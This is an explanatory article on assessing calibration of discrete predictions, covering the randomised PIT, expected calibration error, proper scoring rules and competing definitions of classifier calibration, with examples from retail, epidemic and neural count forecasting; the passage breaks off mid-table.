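# Assessing probabilistic calibration when AI outputs are discrete tokens or counts

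## What calibration means for a discrete prediction

Probabilistic predictions are calibrated when events happen as often as the predicted probabilities imply. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 60% of the days for which they forecast a 60% chance of rain. The idea comes from weather forecasting and statistics, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to systems that label images, predict counts or write text.

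Calibration matters because it lets people act on a predicted probability as if it were the true one. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9, so anyone who knew the true chance of rain would carry it whenever that chance was at least 10%. If the person has only an imperfect but calibrated forecast, the 10% rule is still the best one. Gopalan and Hu prove that the same holds for any decision that depends on a yes-or-no event, whatever the payoffs.

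### The predictive distribution

Suppose a model predicts how many errors a program contains, and assigns probability 0.6 to no errors, 0.3 to one error and 0.1 to two. These probabilities, which cover every possible outcome, are the model's *predictive distribution*. The mass function $f$ gives the probability of each value, so $f(0)=0.6$, $f(1)=0.3$ and $f(2)=0.1$. The cumulative function $F$ gives the probability that the number of errors is at most a given value, so $F(0)=0.6$, $F(1)=0.9$ and $F(2)=1$.

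The standard check for continuous quantities, such as temperature, evaluates $F$ at each observed outcome. The resulting values, called the probability integral transform (PIT), spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are right. In the program example, $F$ takes only the values 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so the PIT values pile up at those three points even when the forecast is perfect. One fix, the randomised PIT, uses random numbers to spread out each pile, but much of the work on discrete outcomes starts from other definitions.

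The appropriate definition of calibration depends on the kind of outcome. Counts have an order and often no upper limit, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes them as a middle ground between classes and continuous quantities. Classes, such as the breed of a dog in a photograph, have no order, so "less than or equal to" has no meaning for them until someone numbers them. Tokens, the words, parts of words or symbols that a language model outputs one at a time, also have no natural order. The vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it.

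At each step, a language model computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $\exp(z_k)/\sum_j \exp(z_j)$. The system then picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, while a *post-trained model* is the same model after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

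### Auto-calibration and marginal calibration

The strongest definition that involves only the forecast and the outcome is *auto-calibration*. Writing $Y$ for the outcome, it requires

$$P(Y=y \mid f) = f(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Among all the programs for which the model gave exactly the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% should have no errors, 30% should have one and 10% should have two. The frequencies must also match the probabilities for every other distribution the model gives. Some machine-learning papers call this canonical calibration.

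*Marginal calibration* asks for much less:

$$P(Y=y) = \mathbb{E}[f(y)] \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Here, for each outcome, the average predicted probability has to equal the outcome's overall frequency. This is easy to check for counts by adding up the predicted probabilities of zero across all cases, comparing the total with the number of zeros observed, and doing the same for one, two and so on. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* shows this comparison for goals in football matches using a rootogram, a histogram-style plot.

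Auto-calibration implies marginal calibration, since the second equation is the first one averaged over all forecasts. The reverse does not hold, as an extension of the example shows. Suppose half the programs are short and half are long. Short programs have 0, 1 or 2 errors with true probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and long ones with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the overall frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An overconfident forecaster gives 1, 0, 0 for every short program and 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 for every long one. These forecasts also average to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated. It is not auto-calibrated, because one in ten of the programs it forecast as certain to be error-free has an error.

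Resin and colleagues describe another case, in which the forecaster draws a few values at random from the true overall distribution and reports their frequencies as the forecast. With a single draw, the forecaster announces one value with certainty each time. Over many cases the announcements match the overall frequencies, but each one is far too confident. They point out that this case covers many methods that build a distribution from samples, including weather ensembles and generative neural networks.

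Testing auto-calibration directly is feasible for a yes-or-no outcome, because the whole forecast is one number and a tester can group similar numbers. With more outcomes, the tester needs many cases that share the same full distribution, and over a vocabulary of thousands of tokens hardly any two forecasts will coincide. Researchers therefore test weaker conditions, such as whether the top-ranked class is right as often as its probability implies (confidence calibration), or whether each class separately occurs as often as predicted (class-wise calibration). Names vary, though, and Resin and colleagues cite work that calls the class-wise condition "marginal calibration", so checking the formulas helps when comparing two papers.

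### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster who ignores the length of the program and always answers 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 is auto-calibrated, because there is only one forecast to condition on and outcomes follow it exactly. But the forecast is useless to anyone deciding which programs to review first. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast, after predicting tomorrow's weather from the historical record alone.

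A prediction can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for every subgroup. Here, 0.6 is too low for short programs and too high for long ones. Gopalan and Hu raise the same concern about a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for the few patients with a particular medical history.

The constant forecaster lacks *sharpness*, the concentration of the predictive distribution. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that forecasters make their distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. In a simulation, they drew each outcome from a normal distribution whose mean changed from case to case. An ideal forecaster knew the mean each time, and a climatological forecaster always gave the overall distribution. Both passed the PIT check, but the 90% prediction intervals were 3.29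 units wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one.

Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so it says nothing about whether they are right. A forecaster who is always certain is perfectly sharp. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, measures sharpness as the average predicted standard deviation and warns users to read it alongside other measures. (For unordered classes a standard deviation has no meaning, and concentration has to come from the probabilities themselves.)

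### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Analysts usually plot calibration for yes-or-no events in a *reliability diagram*. They sort predictions into bins of similar probability, then plot the observed frequency of the event in each bin against the bin's average predicted probability. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal.

Take ten programs and the event "this program contains an error", with five bins of equal width:

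| Predicted probability | Programs | With an error | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to 0.17, which is the *expected calibration error* (ECE) of these predictions. In general,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert o_m - e_m \rvert,$$

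where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$, $e_m$ is their average and $o_m$ is the observed frequency. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) gives this formula with ten bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied it to the top-ranked class of image and document classifiers. They also note that a reliability diagram does not show how many predictions sit in each bin, so a dramatic gap may rest on a handful of cases.

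Small samples can also make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. With three programs, the share with an error can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the middle row would always show a gap of at least 0.07.

The choice of bins also affects the ECE. If the analyst uses two bins instead of five, the predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 fall in the same bin. The 0.6 predictions were too high and the 0.9 predictions too low, so their errors partly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.11. With one bin it falls to 0.01, even though the predictions haven't changed. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains why for a version of the measure that squares the gaps. In that version, the binned error is the exact error of a coarser predictor that replaces each probability with the average of its bin, which hides miscalibration inside the bin.

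Even without bins, ECE can jump when the forecasts change by too little to matter in practice. Gopalan and Hu describe two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. If the forecasts change to 0.499 for the first case and 0.501 for the second, the exact ECE rises to 0.499. If these new forecasts are binned, the ECE depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even, because an even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and separates the two cases.

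*Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The result differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins, because the model kept to a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found that changing the number of bins can reverse which of two predictors looks better calibrated. A small difference in ECE is therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another, at least until someone repeats the calculation with other bins.

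Even a perfect ECE would not distinguish a classifier that is always right from one that always gives the overall frequency. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that the yes-or-no version of ECE is zero for both.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does as well. If $q$ is the true distribution and $S(f,y)$ the penalty, propriety means

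$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\,S(q,Y) \le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\,S(f,Y) \quad \text{for every } f.$$

Many natural-looking penalties favor forecasts that differ from the true probability. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6 and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). The average penalty is 0.48 for a forecast of 0.6, but only 0.40 for a forecast of 1, which wrongly treats the event as certain.

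Three proper scores matter most for discrete outcomes:

- The log score is $-\ln f(y)$. It looks only at the probability of what happened.
- The Brier score is $\sum_k (f(k)-\mathbf{1}\{y=k\})^2$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. It compares the whole mass function with the outcome.
- The ranked probability score is $\sum_k (F(k)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le k\})^2$. It does the same with the cumulative function.

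For the forecast 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 they give:

| Errors observed | Log score | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.26 | 1.17 |

Only the ranked probability score takes account of order. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software library, illustrates this with three ordered categories. To apply the illustration to the program example, suppose the program has two errors. A forecaster who was certain of one error and a forecaster who was certain of none get the same Brier score, 2, and the same infinite log score. Their ranked probability scores are 1 and 2, so the closer forecast is penalised less. The score also works for counts with no upper limit, and *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) recommends it as an alternative that is less sensitive to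 extreme observations. Classes and tokens have no order, and the log score is the usual choice for them. It is also the loss that developers minimise when they train a base model.

A good score does not show that a forecaster is calibrated, because the score mixes calibration with other things. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out the standard decomposition:

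$$\text{expected score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is the distance between the forecast and the actual distribution of outcomes given that forecast. Discrimination is how far those actual distributions differ from the overall frequencies, and uncertainty is the difficulty of the problem itself. With the Brier score, the short and long programs give:

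| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Informed (true probabilities for each length) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated but still scores better than the constant forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. Two forecasters who lacked marginal calibration had average log scores of 1.52 and 1.53, where lower is better, compared with 1.75 for the climatological forecaster.

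The verdict can also depend on which proper score the analyst picks. Under the log score, the overconfident forecaster receives an infinite penalty because it gave zero probability to errors that occur in some short programs. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements over imperfect forecasters persist even with unlimited data.

The split is easy in the program example because the true probabilities are known. On real data, the analyst has to estimate how outcomes are distributed given each forecast, which is also what makes auto-calibration so hard to test. In practice, analysts use a weaker notion of calibration instead, and Resin and colleagues warn that the choice of notion directly affects the estimated miscalibration.

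## Judging counts by the rank of the outcome

Auto-calibration is hard to test directly, so people who forecast counts usually check a weaker condition, that the observed counts look like random draws from the forecasts. The idea comes from statisticians including Philip Dawid, Tilmann Gneiting, Claudia Czado and Leonhard Held.

### The case for ranks

A tester has only one outcome to compare with each predictive distribution, and the distribution usually changes from case to case. A shop may expect to sell two units of one product and two hundred of another. Ranks put such cases on a common scale. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the tester could draw 99 values from the forecast and sort them together with the observed value. If the forecast is right, the observed value is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions.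 Meteorologists plot these positions over many days in a *rank histogram*, which should be roughly flat. The PIT gives the same information without sampling, because $F(y)$ is the share of draws that would fall at or below $y$ in the long run.

This check needs only pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Dawid argued in 1984 that testers should judge forecasts on those pairs alone, and Gneiting and colleagues adopt the same principle. A tester can therefore compare a neural network, an epidemiological model and a human expert without knowing how any of them works. Every case also contributes to the same histogram, even if no two forecasts are alike. When forecasts fail the check, the shape of the histogram is a clue to what is wrong with them.

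### Why the plain PIT fails for counts

For a continuous forecast, the proof that the PIT is uniform takes a few lines. Suppose $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing, and the outcome $Y$ really follows $F$. For any number $s$ between 0 and 1, there is exactly one value $q$ with $F(q)=s$. Because $F$ is increasing, $F(Y)\le s$ happens exactly when $Y\le q$. Therefore

$$P(F(Y)\le s)=P(Y\le q)=F(q)=s,$$

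which is what it means for $F(Y)$ to be uniform. The result is the same whatever the distribution, so values from different forecasts can go into one histogram.

The proof needs a value $q$ with $F(q)=s$ for every $s$, but a count forecast has one only for a few values of $s$. The program forecast gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to zero, one and two errors, so no number of errors has a cumulative probability of 0.7. $F(Y)\le 0.7$ happens only when the program has no errors, which has probability 0.6 rather than 0.7. Yang (2019), in *Diagnostics for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, proves that the equation holds only when $s$ is a value that $F$ takes. For any other $s$, the probability that $F(Y)\le s$ is less than $s$.

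The plain PIT values are therefore too high on average. If the program forecast is perfect, $F(Y)$ equals 0.6, 0.9 or 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its mean is

$$0.6\times0.6+0.3\times0.9+0.1\times1=0.73,$$

compared with 0.5 for a uniform variable. An analyst who took these values at face value would conclude that the forecaster predicts too few errors. More data would not help, because 0.73 is the exact long-run average.

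The excess over 0.5 is always half the sum of the squared probabilities, which here is $(0.36+0.09+0.01)/2=0.23$. It shrinks as the forecast spreads over more values. For a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 100, the excess is only about 0.014. The failure matters most for low counts, such as daily sales of a slow-moving product or weekly cases of a rare disease.

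### The randomised PIT

The usual solution is to give each count a stretch of the scale instead of a single point. In the program example, zero errors gets the stretch from 0 to 0.6, one error gets 0.6 to 0.9, and two errors gets 0.9 to 1. The tester then picks a random point within the stretch that belongs to the observed count:

$$Z=F(y-1)+v\,\bigl(F(y)-F(y-1)\bigr),$$

where $v$ is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the outcome, and $F(-1)=0$. If a program has one error and the computer draws $v=0.5$, then $Z=0.6+0.5\times0.3=0.75$.

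$Z$ is uniform when the forecast is correct. The stretch for a particular count $y$ has length $f(y)$, and $Z$ lands in it exactly when $Y=y$, which happens with probability $f(y)$. Within the stretch, $Z$ is uniform by construction, so its density there is $f(y)/f(y)=1$. The stretches cover the whole scale without overlapping, so the density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits this general version to Brockwell (2007) and uses it to define *probabilistic calibration* as the randomised PIT being uniform over all cases. The proof applies separately to each group of cases that share a forecast, so every auto-calibrated forecaster is also probabilistically calibrated. Resin and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes. Probabilistic calibration is the weaker condition when there are three or more possible outcomes.

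Statisticians disagree about whether a test should use random numbers. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) proposed a version without them in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*.

### A misprint in the formula

Analysts who look up the randomised PIT may find the wrong formula. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, describe a software package that several collaborative COVID-19 forecasting projects have used. Their paper gives the formula as

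$$F(y)+v\,\bigl(F(y)-F(y-1)\bigr),$$

with $F(y)$ in place of the first $F(y-1)$. For a program with one error and $v=0.5$, this gives $0.9+0.15=1.05$, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Under a perfect program forecast, the misprinted formula never gives a value below 0.6, and its average is 0.96.

The same formula appears in an earlier paper on Ebola forecasts, *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019). Sebastian Funk co-wrote both papers.

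The package's code, in *R/metrics-sample.R*, correctly starts from the share of forecast samples at or below $y-1$ and adds a random fraction of the step up to the share at or below $y$. But the help text in the same file repeats the misprint, as does the manual page for *pit_histogram_sample* in a build from August 2025. People who write their own code from the documentation will therefore get incorrect values.

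The code also draws one random number per repetition and applies it to every outcome, instead of drawing a new one for each. With a single repetition, a perfect program forecast would produce only three distinct values, such as 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95. Averaging over many repetitions solves this, and the example in the documentation uses 30.

### Reading the histogram

A flat histogram is consistent with calibration. Three other shapes are common:

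- **U-shaped:** the forecasts are usually too narrow, so too many outcomes fall in their tails.
- **Humped:** the forecasts are too wide, so outcomes cluster near the middle.
- **Sloped:** the forecasts are biased. If the bars rise to the right, the observed counts are higher than predicted; if they fall, the counts are lower.

The U and the hump are easy to mix up, and Aptech's manual for its GAUSS software reverses them. To tell them apart, it helps to picture an extremely narrow forecast. Nearly every outcome lies outside it, so the PIT values pile up near 0 and 1, forming the U.

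For a count model, a U often means that the modeller assumed a Poisson distribution when the counts vary more than that. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, which leaves no room for causes that the model does not know about. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) proves this in general. If the true rate is $\lambda$ and the model has only the information $X$, then

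$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}[\lambda\mid X]+\mathrm{Var}(\lambda\mid X).$$

The first term is the mean of the count. The second is positive whenever $X$ does not determine the rate, so a Poisson forecast is too narrow even if its mean is correct.

Suppose half of all programs come from careful developers and have 0.5 errors on average, while the other half have 3.5. A model that cannot tell them apart predicts a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 for every program. The mean is right, but the actual variance is 4.25 instead of 2:

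| Errors | Forecast probability | Actual frequency | Average height of the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 5 or more | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.6 |

Programs with no errors and programs with many are both more common than predicted, which produces the U shape. Modellers often respond by switching to the negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for the extra variance. A hump after this switch suggests that the model now allows for too much variation.

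The shapes can suggest a cause but don't prove it. Forecasts that are too high half the time and too low the other half can also produce a U, even if each has the right width. Low counts also limit what the histogram can show. If every forecast gives zero a probability of 0.6, the zeros spread evenly over the first six of ten bars, and those bars can only rise or fall together.

Bosse and colleagues advise against statistical tests of uniformity in most applied work, even though the tests seem more objective. Forecasts made at the same time tend to be wrong together, which violates the tests' assumptions. Bosse and colleagues also found the tests too strict to be useful for comparing models, because even slight miscalibration leads to rejection.

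### Retail sales and spare parts

Shops increasingly forecast daily sales of individual products, and most of these counts are low. *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* (Kolassa, 2016) uses the randomised PIT and proper scoring rules to compare several models on two datasets of daily retail sales. Kolassa argues that continuous approximations no longer work for such low counts, and that planning stock requires the whole predictive distribution.

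Kolassa also argues that common accuracy measures, such as the mean absolute error, are inherently unsuitable for counts. Suppose a product has 0, 1 or 2 sales a day, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Predicting zero sales every day has a mean absolute error of 0.5, while predicting the true average of 0.5 sales has an error of 0.6, so a shop that chose its forecasts by this measure would never restock the product.

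Spare parts are an extreme case, because on most days nobody orders a given part. Wang, Kang and Petropoulos (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, combined nine forecasting methods, including Poisson and negative binomial models and a neural network. The combinations produced better forecasts than the individual methods, but there was a trade-off between forecasting well and managing inventory well.

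Wang and colleagues also describe a dispute about what to evaluate. Boylan and Syntetos argued in 2006 that judging the whole distribution can mislead, because stock decisions depend on its upper end. Kolassa replied that a single quantile may not be enough. Boylan and Syntetos's concern applies to the randomised PIT. If a part has a 90% chance of no orders, zeros take up nine tenths of the scale, and only the last tenth contains information about order size. Someone who mainly wants to avoid running out should therefore check the upper quantiles separately.

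### Epidemic forecasts

Funk and colleagues used the randomised PIT to evaluate their forecasts from the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in the Western Area of Sierra Leone. They had published the forecasts weekly during the epidemic to help plan the response. Afterwards they compared 16 variants of their forecasting model, which differed in how they projected transmission and whether they included random variation.

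For each variant, they tested whether the randomised PIT was uniform. They repeated the test with ten sets of random numbers and averaged the p-values, which barely changed from one set to the next. A low p-value means that the PIT values would be surprising if the forecasts were right:

| Variant | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best calibrated | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
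| Published during the epidemic | 0.02 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The public forecasts were miscalibrated at every horizon. Funk and colleagues write that they would have noticed this and switched to a better variant if they had tracked calibration at the time.

The results for the best variant are less conclusive. The epidemic was short, so the researchers could test only 24 one-week and 23 two-week forecasts. With so few, a p-value of 0.26 is weak evidence of good calibration, especially for a variant they picked from 16 after seeing the results.

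Better-calibrated models sometimes scored worse. At two weeks, a simple time-series model with a p-value of only 0.03 had a ranked probability score of 43, compared with 50 for the best-calibrated variant (lower is better). Funk and colleagues recommend discarding miscalibrated models first, then using a score to choose among the rest. They reason that planners need reliable probabilities to judge how likely a worst-case scenario is.

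### Neural count models

Researchers now apply the same check to neural networks that predict counts. These networks usually output the parameters of a count distribution, so researchers can compute $F$ directly. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* uses the randomised PIT to check a recurrent network that forecasts dengue in Freetown, Sierra Leone, up to three months ahead. It also warns that tests of uniformity may miss problems when samples are small.

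*SlotFlow-GB* (2026) applies the check to a count unrelated to time. Its network estimates how many pairs of orbiting stars contribute to a simulated gravitational-wave signal.

Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, reports a problem that this check can miss. Huang trained a network to forecast weekly cases of four diseases, including syphilis and legionellosis, in Japan's 47 prefectures. The network predicts the mean and spread of a negative binomial distribution from recent cases in the prefecture and neighbouring prefectures. On a proper score for prediction intervals, it did 0.6% to 1.0% better for every disease than three combined Temporal Fusion Transformers, a common type of forecasting network, though the difference was statistically clear for only one disease.

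Yet the model's 95% prediction intervals for national totals contained the actual total in only 81% to 92% of weeks. The model treats the prefectures as independent of each other once it has accounted for past cases, but their errors tend to go in the same direction, so the total varies more than the model predicts. If 47 prefectures had equal variances and a correlation of just 0.02 between each pair, the variance of the total would be nearly double what it would be under independence, and a 95% interval that ignored the correlation would contain the actual total in only about 84% of weeks.

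The PIT check cannot detect this when it is applied to each count separately. A health ministry that plans for the whole country would also need to compute the PIT for the national total.

### What a flat histogram guarantees

Probabilistic calibration guarantees that prediction intervals contain the outcome at least as often as their nominal level. If the randomised PIT is uniform, it lies between 0.05 and 0.95 in 90% of cases. In those cases the observed count lies between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the forecast, so the interval between those quantiles contains the outcome at least 90% of the time.

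For continuous quantities, the coverage is exactly 90%. For counts it can be much higher, because the interval has to begin and end at whole numbers. The 25% and 75% quantiles of the program forecast are 0 and 1, so its "50%" interval contains 90% of outcomes even when the forecast is perfect. To judge such an interval fairly, an analyst should compare its coverage with the probability the forecast assigned to it, which is 90% in this example.

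The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. Drawing on an example by Thomas Hamill, Gneiting and colleagues simulated a forecaster whose every forecast was wrong. Each forecast was randomly half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or 1.3 times as wide as it should have been. Over 10,000 cases, the PIT histogram still looked flat, and the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes.

The same thing can happen with counts. Suppose short and long programs are again equally common, but now with these probabilities of zero, one and two errors:

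| Programs | Forecast | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Long | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

Both forecasts are wrong, but the randomised PIT is exactly uniform over all programs:

| Randomised PIT | Short programs | Long programs | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
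| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 30% | 25% |

The forecasts are too high for short programs and too low for long ones, and the two slopes cancel.

Real forecasts can also have errors that cancel. Bosse and colleagues report that a baseline model's 50% prediction intervals for COVID-19 in Europe in 2021 contained 38% of the case counts and 64% of the death counts. Pooling the two in equal numbers would give 51%, which looks almost perfect, although the intervals were too narrow for cases and too wide for deaths.

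Analysts can catch many of these errors by drawing a separate histogram for each group of cases. *SlotFlow-GB*, for instance, groups its calibration curves by the number of sources to which the network assigns the highest probability. The method works only if the errors do not cancel within the chosen groups.

Checking marginal calibration can reveal miscalibration that the PIT misses. In the example with short and long programs, the forecasts give one error an average probability of 0.25, but only 20% of programs have one error. The PIT can also detect problems with forecasters who pass the marginal check, such as the overconfident forecaster who was certain that every short program was free of errors when one in ten had an error. Each short program with an error gets a PIT of exactly 1, so 5% of all cases pile up at the right edge of the histogram.

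## Judging class probabilities by how often each class occurs

Rank checks need outcomes with a natural order, and most classifiers predict outcomes that have none. Machine-learning researchers therefore compare the predicted probability of each class with how often that class occurs. If a spam filter gives each of 100 emails an 80% chance of being spam, about 80 of them should be spam.

### The case for class probabilities

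This comparison does not depend on how the classes are numbered. *Classifier Calibration* gives the example of an iris with a 70% chance of being setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica. Listing the species in another order would not change how often each should occur.

As with the decision to carry an umbrella, users can act on a simple threshold. If deleting a genuine email is four times as bad as letting a spam email through, the filter should delete only emails with a spam probability above 0.8. In general, the threshold is

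$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

A user who weighs the two kinds of error differently only has to move the threshold. A similar adjustment works when the mix of classes changes. If developers calibrated the filter on mail that was half spam, and an inbox receives four spam emails for every genuine one, any email with a score above 0.2 is more likely to be spam than not. With a miscalibrated filter, each user would have to find a good threshold by experiment, and do so again whenever that weighting or the mix changed.

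### Four definitions

Researchers use four weaker conditions in place of auto-calibration. A classifier that sorts photos into cats, dogs and rabbits might give one photo probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively. We write $\hat y$ for the class with the highest probability (here, cat) and $m$ for that probability (here, 0.8).

*Confidence calibration* requires

$$P(Y=\hat y \mid m)=m.$$

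Among all photos whose top class has probability 0.8, the top class should be right 80% of the time. These photos all go into the same group, whether the classifier labels them as cats, dogs or rabbits.

*Class-wise calibration* requires

$$P(Y=y \mid f(y))=f(y)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

Of the photos that the classifier gives a 15% chance of showing a dog, 15% should show a dog, whether or not dog was the top class. The same must hold for every other probability and every other class.

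*Class-wise confidence calibration* requires

$$P(Y=\hat y \mid \hat y, m)=m.$$

This is confidence calibration checked separately for each top class. For example, 80% of photos labelled "cat, 0.8" should show cats, and 80% of those labelled "dog, 0.8" should show dogs.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, proposed this condition because confidence calibration can mislead the person receiving a prediction. In their example, a system tells half its patients they have disease 1 with probability 0.6, and the other half they have disease 2 with probability 0.6. Only 20% of the first half have disease 1, while everyone in the second half has disease 2. The system is right for 60% of patients overall, so it is confidence calibrated. But a patient who hears "disease 1, 60%" wants to know how often people with that diagnosis have disease 1, which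 is only 20% of the time.

*Modal calibration*, which Resin and colleagues introduced in 2026, requires

$$\arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid \hat y)=\hat y.$$

Among all photos with cat as the top class, cats should be more common than dogs or rabbits. This condition tests only whether the top class is the most common one, whatever the size of the probabilities.

These formulas assume that a single class has the highest probability. Resin and colleagues also cover ties, which are rare for neural networks but common when a forecast comes from a few samples or a human expert. They treat tied classes as a group. If a forecast is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the outcome should be one of the first two classes 80% of the time.

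### Conflicting names

The terms "top-label" and "marginal" calibration mean different things in different papers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) and *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) use "top-label" for confidence calibration and "marginal" for class-wise calibration. Gupta and Ramdas use "top-label" for the stricter condition that they proposed, and statisticians use "marginal" for the much weaker condition on average probabilities.

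| Condition | Other names |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Canonical (Gupta and Ramdas; Marx and colleagues); multiclass (*Classifier Calibration*); joint (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Confidence calibration | Perfect (Guo and colleagues); top-label (Kumar and colleagues; Marx and colleagues) |
| Class-wise confidence calibration | Top-label (Gupta and Ramdas) |
| Class-wise calibration | Marginal (Kumar and colleagues; Marx and colleagues) |

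*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) still treats confidence calibration and top-label calibration as the same thing. A classifier reported to have good "top-label calibration" may therefore have passed either the weak check or the strict one.

### Which conditions imply which

Resin and colleagues worked out how the conditions relate:

- Auto-calibration implies class-wise, class-wise confidence and modal calibration.
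- Class-wise confidence calibration implies confidence calibration.
- Class-wise calibration implies marginal calibration.

These implications follow from averaging. For example, if "cat, 0.8", "dog, 0.8" and "rabbit, 0.8" are each right 80% of the time, then predictions of 0.8 are also right 80% of the time overall. No other implications hold between these conditions, and Resin and colleagues give a counterexample for each one that might seem plausible.

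In one of them, the classifier gives every case the forecast 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, while the classes occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. In the photo example, the classifier always gives cats the highest probability, 0.4, and 40% of the photos do show cats. It therefore passes confidence calibration, and also class-wise confidence calibration because cat is the only class it ever ranks first. But dogs are the most common animal, so always guessing "dog" would be right 50% of the time, compared with 40% for following the classifier and always guessing "cat". The classifier therefore fails modal calibration. It also fails marginal calibration, since dogs have an average probability of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.5.

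Conversely, a classifier can be modally calibrated but far too confident. For example, if only 60% of photos show cats, a classifier that always gives "cat" a probability of 100% is modally calibrated because cats are the most common class.

A more surprising result is that class-wise calibration does not imply confidence calibration. *Classifier Calibration* demonstrates this with 40 cases in four groups, shown here as photos:

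| Forecast (cat, dog, rabbit) | Cats | Dogs | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
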